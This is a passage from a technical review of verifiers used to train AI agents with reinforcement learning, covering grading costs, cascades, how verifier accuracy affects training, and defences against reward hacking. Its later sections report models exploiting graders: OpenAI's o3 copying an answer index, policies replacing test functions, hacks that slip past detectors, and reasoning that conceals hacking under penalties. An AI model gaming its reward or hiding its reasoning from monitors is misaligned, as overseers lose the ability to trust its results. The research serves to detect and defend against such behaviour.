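Rollouts also accumulate across training runs. Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same tasks, the largest for only 32 steps, which adds up to about 70 rollouts per task. ScaleCUA's training allows up to 1,000 steps of 256 rollouts, or about 85 rollouts for each of 3,000 tasks. Both figures are well above the break-even point for an expensive judge but far below it for a cheap single pass.

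### Waiting time

A developer can build checks before training starts, using many machines at once. ScaleCUA's loop averages 222 seconds per accepted task, but with more than 100 workers it processes about 35,000 candidates a day. At that rate, 24,000 tasks take less than 17 hours.

A judge's delay matters only if the trainer has to wait for it. Rollouts finish at different times, so a judge can grade the early ones while the others are still running. Wang and colleagues graded asynchronously and report negligible added delay. Only verdicts on the last rollouts can delay a step. ScaleCUA's steps averaged 672 seconds for desktop tasks, so waiting 97 seconds for a final VeriCUA verdict would make such a step about 14% longer.

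The Universal Verifier rates all the screenshots in parallel and then analyses the selected ones in parallel, so the 65 calls in a run take about ten rounds instead of running one after another.

Judges that investigate also occupy the environment. ScaleCUA's average rollout uses a container for 540 seconds, and keeping it open for another 97 seconds would add 18% to that time. The alternative is to save a snapshot and inspect it later. On AndroidWorld, loading a snapshot took Sun and colleagues about 15 seconds.

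### What a wrong verdict costs

The cheapest grading method can cost more overall if its verdicts waste training. Lv and colleagues used 64 H800 graphics processors, so a 672-second step with 256 rollouts took about 12 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, each rollout cost about 9.3 cents, more than 50 times the price of Wang and colleagues' verdict. That cost includes the rollout's share of the weight update but not the machines that ran the desktops.

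Random errors make training slower, by a factor of roughly 1/J according to the theory of Rad and colleagues. If r is the cost of a rollout and v the cost of its verdict, the cost of reaching a given success rate is therefore proportional to

$$\frac{r+v}{J}$$

On the live phone tasks, the judge that saw only the final screenshot had a J of 0.54, and VeriCUA had a J of 0.80. With r at 9.3 cents and the simple judge at 0.18 cents, VeriCUA would be worth using at up to 4.7 cents a verdict, about 27 times the simple judge's cost. VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens per rollout on those tasks, so it would stay under that limit if tokens cost less than about $1.20 per million on average. This calculation counts VeriCUA's abstentions as rejections.

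Extra training does not make up for a false positive that the policy learns to exploit. At the assumed price, 1,000 steps of ScaleCUA's training cost about $24,000. Losing one such run would cost eight times as much as building 3,000 checks at $1 each, which comes to $3,000.

Untested checks can waste rollouts too. About a third of the checks that GPT-6 Astra wrote in one of Yin and colleagues' batches rejected every solution. If a third of tasks are useless and each task gets 30 rollouts at 9.3 cents each, the waste averages 93 cents per task, close to the whole price of ScaleCUA's loop. A trainer can limit the loss by dropping tasks that never produce a pass, but this also drops tasks that are merely hard. Running each check on one known solution would catch most of these faults for about the price of a rollout.

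Spending a dollar on testing doesn't guarantee a good check, however. In the expert audit of ScaleCUA's checks, the appendix reports that they passed 11 of 43 failed runs (26%) and rejected 17 of 117 successful ones (15%), giving a J of about 0.6. The sample of failures is small, but these results don't suggest that the checks are more accurate than a good judge.

### Letting a cheap check decide first

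A cascade runs a verifier that needs little compute on every rollout, and one that needs more only where the first verdict is doubtful. In mathematics, the usual cascade first uses rules to compare each answer with a key, then sends only the rejected answers to a language model. TinyV, the small model that Cai and colleagues used to estimate false negatives, checks these rejected answers.

The design suits rules that almost never pass a wrong answer but often miss a correct one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, an earlier version of their study of judges that policies learned to exploit. Rule-based checkers had a precision above 99% but rejected about 14% of correct answers. Using a model to recheck the rejected answers raised the share of correct answers recognized by about 3 percentage points on average, while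 precision stayed above 98%.

In training, some verifier models raised the policy's average accuracy by more than 3 points over rules alone, but policies learned to exploit others. Cai and colleagues found that counting TinyV's corrections as passes usually did more harm than good.

A cascade saves more when the policy succeeds more often. Suppose the rules pass 1% of wrong answers and reject 14% of correct ones. If the policy succeeds 80% of the time, the rules accept 69% of the rollouts and the model grades the other 31%. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, the model grades 95% of the rollouts, so the cascade saves almost nothing on hard tasks.

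It can also do harm there, because every failure gets a second chance to pass. If FPR₂ and FNR₂ are the model's error rates on the answers that the rules reject, the cascade's error rates are

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \mathrm{FPR}_1 + (1-\mathrm{FPR}_1)\,\mathrm{FPR}_2, \qquad \mathrm{FNR} = \mathrm{FNR}_1\,\mathrm{FNR}_2$$

If the model passes 10% of the wrong answers it sees and rejects 40% of the correct ones, the overall false negative rate falls from 14% to 5.6%, but the false positive rate rises from 1% to 10.9%. When only 5% of the policy's answers are correct, precision drops from 82% to 31%. Huang and colleagues' figure of 98% comes from answers by a strong model, so precision could still fall this far with a weak policy.

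For hard agent tasks, the opposite order seems more cost-effective, with a cheap verifier rejecting rollouts first and a more expensive one checking those that pass. With a success rate of 5% and error rates of 5%, only 9.5% of rollouts pass the first verifier, and half of those passes are false. A second verifier with independent error rates of 10% would raise precision to 90% but lose a tenth of the real successes. At 11 cents a verdict, it would add about 1 cent per rollout. If both verifiers accept the same false summary, though, the second check won't catch the error.

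Sun and colleagues measured a cascade in which VeriCUA's exploration checks the runs that a single-pass judge has rejected. The judge rejected 625 of the 1,019 OSReward recordings, and 84% of those rejections were correct. VeriCUA confirmed 179 of the 625 rejections, and 93% of the confirmed ones were correct. The confirmed failures are more reliable training data, but the procedure left out more than two thirds of the rejected runs.

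The cheapest cascade is Wang and colleagues' rule, which ends a rollout over badly formed tool calls and so avoids paying for the judge and the remaining turns.

### More votes, more evidence or a stronger model?

Repeated votes are an inefficient way to improve accuracy if the judge keeps making the same mistake. Sun and colleagues compared several methods at similar budgets on the OSReward recordings. Running TRM, a single-pass judge, ten times raised its accuracy from 82.2% to 83.5% overall and from 57.4% to 58.5% on the hard recordings. VeriCUA, with a restricted budget, reached 86.4% overall and 68.7% on the hard recordings.

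But a different single-pass judge, supplied with OSReward, did about as well as VeriCUA on the full set with one call to the same model. For ordinary recordings, improving the prompt therefore helped more than taking ten votes, and about as much as an investigation. Voting is more useful when a judge's verdicts are unstable but usually right. For Wang and colleagues, three votes would raise the cost of grading from $1.80 to $5.40 per step, which is still small compared with the likely cost of the rollouts.

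One call to a stronger model can also be cheaper than a longer investigation by a weaker one. On the hard recordings, one call to Claude Opus 4.8 nearly matched VeriCUA with Gemini 3 Flash. VeriCUA used roughly 40 times as many tokens as a typical single call, so the Opus call would be cheaper unless Opus tokens cost about 40 times as much as Flash tokens.

An investigating judge is a better choice when the decisive evidence is missing from the recording and the environment is still available. Even then, a new kind of evidence helps more than another identical pass. On a set of difficult phone runs, combining three VeriCUA passes did only modestly better than the best single pass. Adding a pass that could also look at images raised agreement with the official grader to 87%. Each pass used 43,000 to 51,000 tokens, so a trainer might reserve the extra pass for runs where the first one abstains.

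Leaving out evidence can also save money. On WebArena recordings, VeriCUA used 252,000 tokens with screenshots and page structure, and 178,000 with page structure alone. Without the screenshots, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 76.7%, although VeriCUA settled more of the cases.

A tested check is the best value when a program can read the required result and the task will be used many times, or when one grader serves many tasks, as on KernelBench. For a task that a policy will attempt only 30 times, a single-pass judge with good evidence is cheaper, unless its errors waste enough training to cancel the savings.

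## Does a more accurate verifier train a better agent?

An expensive verifier is worth paying for only if it produces a better agent. Two studies trained agents on the same tasks with different verifiers, and in both, the choice of verifier changed the results by several points. It is less clear that accuracy, as researchers usually measure it, caused the difference. In mathematics, a much more accurate verifier has sometimes made almost no difference to the trained policy.

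### Three verifiers for the same tool-using agents

Wang and colleagues' main verifier is a judge that reads the trajectory and a list of database changes extracted by code. To see what each part contributed, they also trained agents with the judge alone, given only the trajectory, and with the code alone, which inspected the database changes and the final answer. They tested the agents on three benchmarks not used in training: BFCLv3 for function calls, τ²-bench for customer service and MCP-Universe for real online tools.

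| Model | Verifier | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench, one attempt | τ²-bench, four attempts | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Untrained | 54.9 | 15.8 | 34.9 | 6.1 |
| | Judge only | 51.9 | 15.6 | 36.0 | 6.7 |
| | Code only | 55.7 | 14.9 | 32.0 | 6.1 |
| | Judge with code | 64.5 | 22.6 | 43.9 | 6.7 |
| 8B | Untrained | 53.8 | 26.4 | 50.7 | 6.7 |
| | Judge only | 55.5 | 26.4 | 52.5 | 10.6 |
| | Code only | 60.0 | 29.6 | 52.9 | 5.6 |
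| | Judge with code | 65.9 | 33.5 | 55.4 | 11.2 |
| 14B | Untrained | 61.3 | 36.7 | 55.4 | 8.4 |
| | Judge only | 65.4 | 31.0 | 55.8 | 10.6 |
| | Code only | 65.0 | 29.5 | 53.6 | 8.4 |
| | Judge with code | 70.2 | 39.0 | 57.2 | 12.3 |

The judge with code came first in every comparison, apart from one tie, and was the only verifier that always improved on the untrained model. Wang and colleagues also write that code alone improves on the judge alone. That holds on BFCLv3 for the two smaller models, but code alone scored lower in 8 of the 12 comparisons, including all four at 14B. Some of these gaps are tiny. The largest in relative terms is on MCP-Universe at 8B where, going by the percentages, the agent trained with code alone solved 10 of 179 tasks and the one trained with the judge alone solved 19.

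Training with only half of the verifier could be worse than no training. On τ²-bench, the 14B model's first-attempt success fell from 36.7% to 31.0% after training with the judge alone and to 29.5% with the code alone. It rose to 39.0% when the judge also had the code's evidence. All three runs used the same training tasks, so the tasks alone probably don't explain the drops. They may have contributed, because they didn't include conversation with a customer, which the benchmark requires.

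Faulty environments probably explain much of the trouble with using code alone as the verifier. When two language models audited 100 of the generated environments, one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. A bug can leave the database in an unexpected state after a sound attempt, and a strict comparison then rejects the attempt.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy. The two judges gave 0.1 for partial completion while the code gave only 0 or 1, so the rewards also differed in form. The comparison also doesn't report how often each verifier was right.

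### Picking one winner and grading every attempt

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) measured their verifiers before using them to train agents. The verifiers are language models that read a coding agent's whole trajectory and its patch, then answer yes or no to whether the patch resolves the issue. The score, between 0 and 1, is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Grading doesn't involve running tests, although the verifiers were trained on labels from test results.

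Developers often choose a verifier by how well it picks the best of several attempts. Two early versions, A and B, were almost equal on this measure, raising the share of solved tasks by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But when each was used as the training reward, the policy trained with A improved smoothly, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

Two verifiers can both pick a correct attempt as the best and still train an agent differently. Suppose an agent makes two correct and two incorrect attempts at a task. One verifier scores the correct attempts 0.9 and 0.8 and the incorrect ones 0.2 and 0.1. Another scores the correct attempts 0.9 and 0.1 and the incorrect ones 0.8 and 0.7. Both give a correct attempt the highest score. But under the GRPO formula, the second verifier's scores give the incorrect attempts advantages of +0.56 and +0.24 and the lower-scored correct attempt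 −1.69, so training reinforces both incorrect attempts and strongly discourages a correct one.

Shum and colleagues use two further measures to detect such problems. The first is discrimination, or how well the scores separate successes from failures. They measure it with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure:

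$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Pr(\text{score of a success} > \text{score of a failure})$$

In the example, the first verifier has an AUC of 1, which means perfect separation, and the second has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Verifier A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's.

The second measure is calibration, or whether the scores match the actual success rates. If only 60% of the attempts that score around 0.9 are successes, the verifier is overconfident by 0.3. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the attempts into ten bins by score and averages these gaps:

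$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{success rate}_m-\text{average score}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of attempts and nₘ the number in bin m. A's calibration error was about a third of B's.

Good values on these measures don't guarantee a good reward either. A calibrated score doesn't always produce the same average update as true verdicts, though Shum and colleagues argue that it does. If an agent solves a task 30% of the time and the verifier scores every attempt 0.3, the verifier is perfectly calibrated, but every advantage is zero. Adding 0.2 to every score would ruin the calibration without changing any advantage, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

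The AUC has a different weakness. Shum and colleagues calculated it over 16,000 attempts at 500 tasks, so a verifier can do well partly by recognizing which tasks are easy. GRPO compares only attempts at the same task. On attempts by the model Qwen3-Coder-Flash, an older verifier had an AUC of 0.776 and the finished SWE-RM had 0.783. Yet using the older verifier to choose among 32 attempts solved 51.2% of tasks, no better than the 51.6% the model solved with a single attempt. Using SWE-RM to choose solved 62.0%. The older verifier could read only much shorter trajectories, which may explain part of the difference.

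### A reward that combines tests with a score

The final SWE-RM improved training when Shum and colleagues added its score to the test result. A patch that passed the tests earned 1 plus the score, a finished patch that failed earned the score alone, and an unfinished attempt earned the score minus 0.5. The policy trained on this hybrid reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, against 51.8% for one trained on test results alone.

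The gain of three points therefore belongs to the combination. With SWE-RM alone, the policy improved faster at first but did less well later in training. The gain also amounts to only 15 of 500 tasks, with one attempt at each, but the results on four other benchmarks point the same way:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
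| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

In the hybrid reward, a patch that fails the tests can never earn more than one that passes. The verifier's score matters most when every attempt in a group fails, because the tests alone would then give the policy no learning signal. The score helps if the highest-scoring patch is a near miss, or a correct patch that the tests wrongly rejected. Otherwise, training reinforces whichever failed patch the verifier scored highest.

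The last row of the table suggests that a bad verifier can hurt an agent far more than a good one helps. It doesn't show that calibration was the cause, because the verifier in that row also had a lower AUC than SWE-RM, and Shum and colleagues trained it on 5,000 trajectories from one source, against about 100,000 from several sources for SWE-RM. Verifiers A and B had the same amount of training data, but A's came from more models and sources and contained a larger share of successes.

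These two studies contradict the claim in Gupta and Joshi's review, which covers work up to September 2026, that training studies of agentic verification "do not yet exist". Wang and colleagues and Shum and colleagues both trained agents under competing verifiers, and the experiments on repaired websites described earlier also varied the reward. Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that their keyword search may have missed work framed in other terms. But neither of the two studies trained agents under known false positive and false negative rates, or reported how those rates changed on the agent's own trajectories as it learned, so a narrower version of the claim still fits them.

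### When higher accuracy made little difference

In mathematics, it is easier to measure a verifier's accuracy and then train with that verifier. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to find the final answer in a long response and compare it with a reference answer. All of these models were more than 95% accurate on the paper's own test sets.

*VerifyBench*, an independent benchmark by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), contains 2,000 answers, half of them correct, each checked by at least two people. The 8-billion-parameter xVerify model judged 92% of them correctly, compared with 67% for Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker. But according to Gupta and Joshi, training with xVerify as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points over training with Math-Verify.

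Much of the accuracy gap between Math-Verify and xVerify comes from types of answer that a mathematics policy may rarely give. Math-Verify scored 86% on numbers, against 94% for xVerify, but 55% on multiple-choice answers and 52% on text. A checker that rejects everything would score 50% on this set. Gupta and Joshi report that policies in the xVerify study also adapted to Math-Verify by learning to put their final answers in the boxed format it recognizes, which removes many false negatives without changing the checker.

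Accuracy did predict the outcome in another comparison. Gupta and Joshi report that when Yan and colleagues trained policies with several judges, those with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse, and those with 92% or more improved it. The result doesn't show where any threshold lies between the two figures, and a threshold for judges wouldn't apply to other verifiers. Math-Verify was only 67% accurate on the benchmark, yet a policy trained with it did almost as well as one trained with xVerify.

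The harm from the weaker judges also suggests that their errors weren't random. On a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, J equals twice the accuracy minus one. If the 81% accuracy was measured on VerifyBench's balanced set, the judge's J was 0.62, and random errors at that level should only have slowed learning.

A less accurate verifier can train a better policy. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a judge that grades an answer against a list of requirements drawn from the instruction. To limit false positives, each requirement covers one aspect of quality and is objective enough to check automatically. Gupta and Joshi report that this judge trained better policies than specialized reward models did, although it was less accurate on RewardBench, which tests whether a verifier prefers the better of two answers. In early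 experiments, policies still sometimes exploited the judge by writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself.

### The direction of the errors

Two verifiers with the same accuracy can give very different rewards. Suppose both are 90% accurate on a balanced test set. The first passes 2% of failures and rejects 18% of successes, while the second passes 18% of failures and rejects 2% of successes. On a task that the policy solves 5% of the time, 68% of the first verifier's passes are real successes, compared with 22% of the second's.

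This changes the ranking in VerifyBench. On the balanced set, GPT-4o scored 93% and Math-Verify 67%. On a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five strong models had split three to two, Math-Verify scored 76% and GPT-4o 73%. About 71% of the answers in the harder set are wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored nearly as well as GPT-4o. Yan and colleagues observed that larger models are more likely to accept wrong answers. Choosing answers on which language models disagree puts language-model verifiers at a disadvantage, but a policy in training could also drift toward such answers.

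### Accuracy on a moving target

As the policy improves, its mistakes can become harder to recognize, so a verifier's measured accuracy may no longer apply. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of a verifier that had no reference answers. It accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models, but 83% of those from the strongest. With a false positive rate of 83%, J can be no higher than 0.17, which leaves very little signal even if the errors are random. The verifier also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

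Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested whether judges trained on older models' answers can grade newer models' answers. The judges saw one correct and one incorrect answer by the same model to a difficult mathematics problem and had to choose the correct one. The older, weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer, stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. They trained each of three judge models in three ways on the older models' answers, and all nine resulting judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

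Most of the loss seems to come from a mismatch between the answers a judge was trained on and those it has to grade, not simply from the stronger models' answers being harder to judge. When Singh and colleagues trained nine judges on the stronger models' answers instead, eight graded those answers more accurately than the weaker models' answers. These judges were also 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on the stronger models' answers than judges trained on the weaker ones.

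Continuing to train the old judge on newer answers recovered much of this gain. For the two Mistral-family judges, it came within a point of training a new judge from scratch. The judges were usually less accurate on unfamiliar problems than on new answers to problems from their training data, by up to 10 points. In reinforcement learning, the policy returns to the same tasks, so a judge trained on those tasks might do better than its score on new tasks suggests.

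These experiments compared answers from different models rather than from successive versions of one policy, and choosing between two answers is easier than grading one alone. A study in Gupta and Joshi's review provides more direct evidence. Its verifier, which scored individual reasoning steps, lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. Shum and colleagues tested their verifiers on attempts by established coding models, so the published AUC and calibration figures may not hold for the trajectories the policy produced during training.

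### An accurate judge of the wrong criteria

A verifier can also apply its criteria perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a check that looks only at the final reservation will pass an agent that skipped the required confirmation. The quality of the criteria therefore affects training even if the judge stays the same. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, compared with 35.9 for rubrics written with them. In another study, reversing the rubrics' criteria cut the policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some criteria out lowered it only gradually. An incomplete rubric still favours better answers as long as the missing qualities tend to accompany those it rewards. In the medical study described earlier, the missing qualities did not accompany the rewarded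 ones, even with a strong judge.

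## Which defences have worked during training?

Few studies have tested defences against exploitable verifier errors while a policy was learning to exploit those errors. Gupta and Joshi count seven that tested a defence during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or with a few models. Two studies outside their survey tested a second detector and a change to the training algorithm. All of these studies used mathematics, puzzles, short programs or single written answers. For agents that use tools over many steps, most of the evidence comes from models that had already been trained.

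### Retraining the judge on its own mistakes

If a judge passes empty answers, developers can collect those answers, label them as failures and fine-tune the judge on them. Gupta and Joshi report that Li and colleagues did this with the pass-or-fail judge described earlier, with which half of the runs on one dataset had collapsed. Across two datasets, false passes caused eight collapses with the original judge and none with the retrained one. Over ten seeds, the mean number of false passes during training fell from 655 to 42 and the median from 168 to 40. The mean fell more because a few extreme runs had produced most of the original judge's false passes, and there were no such runs with the retrained judge.

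A new search found strings that fooled the retrained judge 8.75% to 31% of the time. The policy didn't collapse onto these strings in these runs, but the experiment tested only one policy with one judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a similar repair, which trains the judge on truncated answers labelled as incorrect. It cut false passes on empty answers to 0.1%, but only in offline tests.

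Other defences change what the verifier checks. In a logic benchmark that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy had to infer a general rule, but the checker tested only whether its answer labelled the examples correctly. Policies learned to list the labels without finding a rule, and by step 500 the reward exceeded the true score by 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. A checker that also tested answers on an equivalent version of the puzzle kept the gap near zero during training.

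In another study, a small policy's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% when its reward came from a model that scores individual reasoning steps. The researchers avoided this by consulting the scoring model only when every rollout in a group had failed. Both repairs worked during training, but each closes a specific loophole and would need redesigning for another task.

### Keeping the grader's files away from the agent

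Some exploits depend on what the agent can access. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 already-trained models on multi-step tasks such as searching server logs or building a data pipeline. The grader ran outside the agent's sandbox and recomputed the answers, but the workspace contained files the agent didn't need, including an index of correct answers for one of the log tasks. Solving that task honestly takes about eight tool calls, but in one run OpenAI's o3 found the index and copied the answers in two calls. The grader accepted the answers because they were correct, and only the record of file access revealed the shortcut.

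Restricting what agents could reach or alter cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no loss of task success. In the log task, the restriction removed the folder that held the index, and the same agent then solved the task as intended. Part of the drop follows from the definition, because the benchmark counts any reading of that folder as an exploit and the folder was no longer there to read. The unchanged success rate is better evidence for the restrictions, since it suggests that the agents could often do the work without the shortcut.

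Thaman did not train any models, so the result doesn't show what a policy would do with thousands of attempts to find another opening. One comparison suggests that the risk is greater there. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned mainly through reinforcement learning, exploited the tasks in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. The two also differ in the rest of their later training, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. (The 13.9% is the highest rate that Thaman's summary gives for any model. The 22.3% that Gupta and Joshi quote from the same study may refer to a harder set of tasks.)

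Tests used to select training data also have to be isolated from the solver. The models that Khalifa and colleagues trained had learned to cheat from worked solutions that passed a test the solver could edit. Gupta and Joshi report that selecting those solutions with the hidden check instead removed the cheating learned this way.

### Acting on what a second detector flags

Developers can leave the verifier as it is and add a detector that looks for reward hacking. When the detector flags a rollout, the trainer can either subtract a penalty from the reward or discard the rollout before the update (screening). In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested both methods during training, with ten seeds per setting. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 400 steps on programming problems, in an environment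 where the model could replace the function that tests its code. Their two detectors were a language-model judge and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations.

Without a detector, every run on the standard problems learned to hack, and most still did with a penalty from either detector, the judge or the probe. The policy trained with the judge's penalty solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and the one trained with the probe's penalty solved slightly fewer. Both solved far fewer than a policy trained without the loophole.

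The detectors had looked accurate before training, but the policy learned to produce hacks that they missed. Wong and colleagues also built artificial detectors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the true labels. These suppressed hacking at least as well as real detectors of similar or higher accuracy, because the policy could not learn to exploit random mistakes. As with verifiers, a detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work.

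A more capable judge worked better during training. Four judges had similar accuracy before training, but policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the detector solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Reasoning before the verdict helped the Qwen judge but made GLM worse. Training probes on hacks from earlier runs in the same environment improved them. Such a probe prevented hacking completely in repeats of those runs with the same random seeds and still suppressed it with new seeds, although the policy's activations then shifted in a way that weakened the probe.

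A penalty half as large as the reward for a correct program did not stop hacking. A penalty twice as large, scaled to the detector's score, suppressed more of it, but in 40% of runs the policy degenerated until it returned only incorrect programs. Screening with a probe prevented the shift in activations, but policies still learned hacks that the probe had never recognized. Screening with the judge brought no benefit.

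Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to medical questions, where the reward favoured agreeing with the patient, and short biographies, where it favoured adding facts, including invented ones. They made the detectors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a stronger judge or screening with a probe. On the medical questions, both improved detectors reduced hacking to the level of a policy trained without the flaw. Performance did not fall with the judge, but fell by 1.2 points with the probe. On the biographies, the improved judge suppressed hacking completely, while the probe reduced it by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the policy learned.

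These experiments used a model that did not write out its reasoning before answering. If a model does, the detector could read its chain of thought, but Wong and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which penalties based on the chain of thought failed to suppress hacking and led to reasoning that concealed it. Developers would then lose useful evidence, since Thaman found an explicit rationale for the exploit in the reasoning of 72% of hacking episodes. This is a reason to read the chain of thought but keep it out of the reward. Even then, the reasoning may not stay informative, because other work cited by Wong and colleagues suggests that penalties based only on the output can also lead to reasoning that conceals hacking.

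### What false alarms cost

A detector that flags honest work makes honesty pay less. In the programming environment, passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned another 0.5. Suppose all code compiles, the penalty is 3 points, and the detector is right with probability a, whether the rollout is a hack or an honest attempt. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability s, the average rewards are

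$$\text{hack} = 3.5-3a, \qquad \text{honest} = 0.5+3s-3(1-a)$$

Wong and colleagues give rewards of 0.8 for a hack and 1.25 for an honest attempt when the detector is 90% accurate and honest attempts succeed 35% of the time. Without false alarms, an honest attempt would earn 1.55, so false alarms reduce its reward by about a fifth.

Honest work earns more reward than hacking only if the detector's accuracy, a, is greater than 1 − s/2, where s is the success rate. Harder problems therefore need a more accurate detector. The threshold is 90% at a success rate of 20%, 82.5% at 35%, and about 76% at 49%. Consistent with this, policies trained on easier problems hacked less often with either detector. Even without a detector, 60% of runs learned to hack when the untrained model could solve 49% of the problems, compared with all runs when it could solve 20%. Hacking also began about 70 steps later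 on the easier problems.

False alarms also distort individual groups. If all sixteen attempts in a group fail and the detector flags one, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of −3.87 and the other failures +0.26 each. Screening avoids this by removing the flagged attempt. But if the flagged attempt is a group's only success, removing it means the policy learns nothing from that group.

### Changing the update

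Some defences change how the algorithm uses the rewards without changing the rewards themselves. The gradient corrections for known error rates are one example, but Gupta and Joshi found no test of them against an exploitable false positive. They also describe a method by Wu and colleagues that finds a pattern in the policy's activations associated with shortcuts and reduces the advantage of rollouts that show it strongly. Training with this method cut Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% and raised the share of problems it solved from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the same pattern only while the model wrote its answers was much less effective, leaving the hacking rate at 72.3%.

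Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a defence that doesn't need to know what the hack looks like. They argue that exploited errors often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the policy makes the reward drop. For example, a judge might pass a wrong answer only if it has one peculiar format. Their method favours flatter regions by maximizing

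$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

Here J is the expected reward, φ stands for the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the regularization. The second term penalizes a large gradient, which means the reward changes quickly as the weights change. To estimate the effect of this term, the trainer computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two gradients. In one set-up, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

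The researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics, using either a rule-based reward or scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Policy | Reward | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B (3.0% untrained) | Rules | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| | Judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
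| 1.5B (37.5% untrained) | Rules | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| | Judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When trained with the judge and no regularization, the larger policy lost almost all its ability. Gradient regularization prevented this and did better than a KL penalty in every comparison. But it didn't make up for the weak judge, since policies trained with rules and no regularization were still more accurate. The results for the smaller model are averages over three seeds.

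In the runs that went wrong, the gradient grew as hacking began, so its size could serve as a warning. It would miss some failures, though, because Ackermann and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can also sit on a flat peak, where their method might even encourage hacking. They didn't observe this, but the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues show how it could happen: once every rollout passes, the gradient vanishes and training reaches a plateau.

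### Using a trusted verifier every few steps

Egashira and colleagues tried replacing their flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals during training. When the flaw would have made accuracy level off, using a perfect verifier every ten steps restored most of the progress, though learning took longer. When the flaw would have caused collapse, the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took a perfect verifier every second step.

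In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work, which passed both verifiers. The flawed verifier then passed every attempt and so gave no training signal, and all further learning came from the steps graded by the perfect verifier.

This makes the method more expensive than it looks. The earlier estimates were 9.3 cents for a rollout, 0.18 cents for a verdict from the cheap verifier and 11 cents for one from the careful verifier. If only one step in ten uses the careful verifier and the model learns nothing from the other nine, each useful rollout costs about $1.06. Using the careful verifier at every second step reduces this to 30 cents, and using it at every step reduces it to 20 cents. Occasional careful grading is therefore worth paying for as protection, but replacing the cheap verifier is better once it passes everything.

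The experiment also assumed that the verifier never makes mistakes, but a careful judge that shares the cheap judge's weakness would reward the same trigger.

### A checking procedure for one training run

No study has tested a complete procedure for catching these problems, but separate findings support each of the following steps.

1. **Measure both error rates on the starting policy's own rollouts.** Have people or a trusted check grade a sample that the training verifier has also graded, and report hard tasks separately. Error rates from another model's outputs may not apply, because they change with the model and the difficulty of the task. The sample also has to be large. If the verifier passes none of 300 failures, its false positive rate could still be 1%, and on tasks that the policy solves 1% of the time, that would make about half of all passes false. Successes may be too rare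 on such tasks to measure the false negative rate, so known solutions have to fill the gap.

2. **Grade some of the rollouts repeatedly.** Five gradings of 100 trajectories were enough for Wang and colleagues to show clear differences in stability between three judges. At the price of their training judge, 500 verdicts would cost about 90 cents. Majority voting is worth adding only if the verdicts vary but are usually right.

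3. **Test the verifier on corrupted and alternative solutions.** The corrupted solutions should include polished work with one serious fault, which the document graders tested by Shi and colleagues failed to reject, as well as empty answers and unsupported claims of success. Valid alternatives matter just as much, because many of the generated checks that Yin and colleagues tested rejected every solution.

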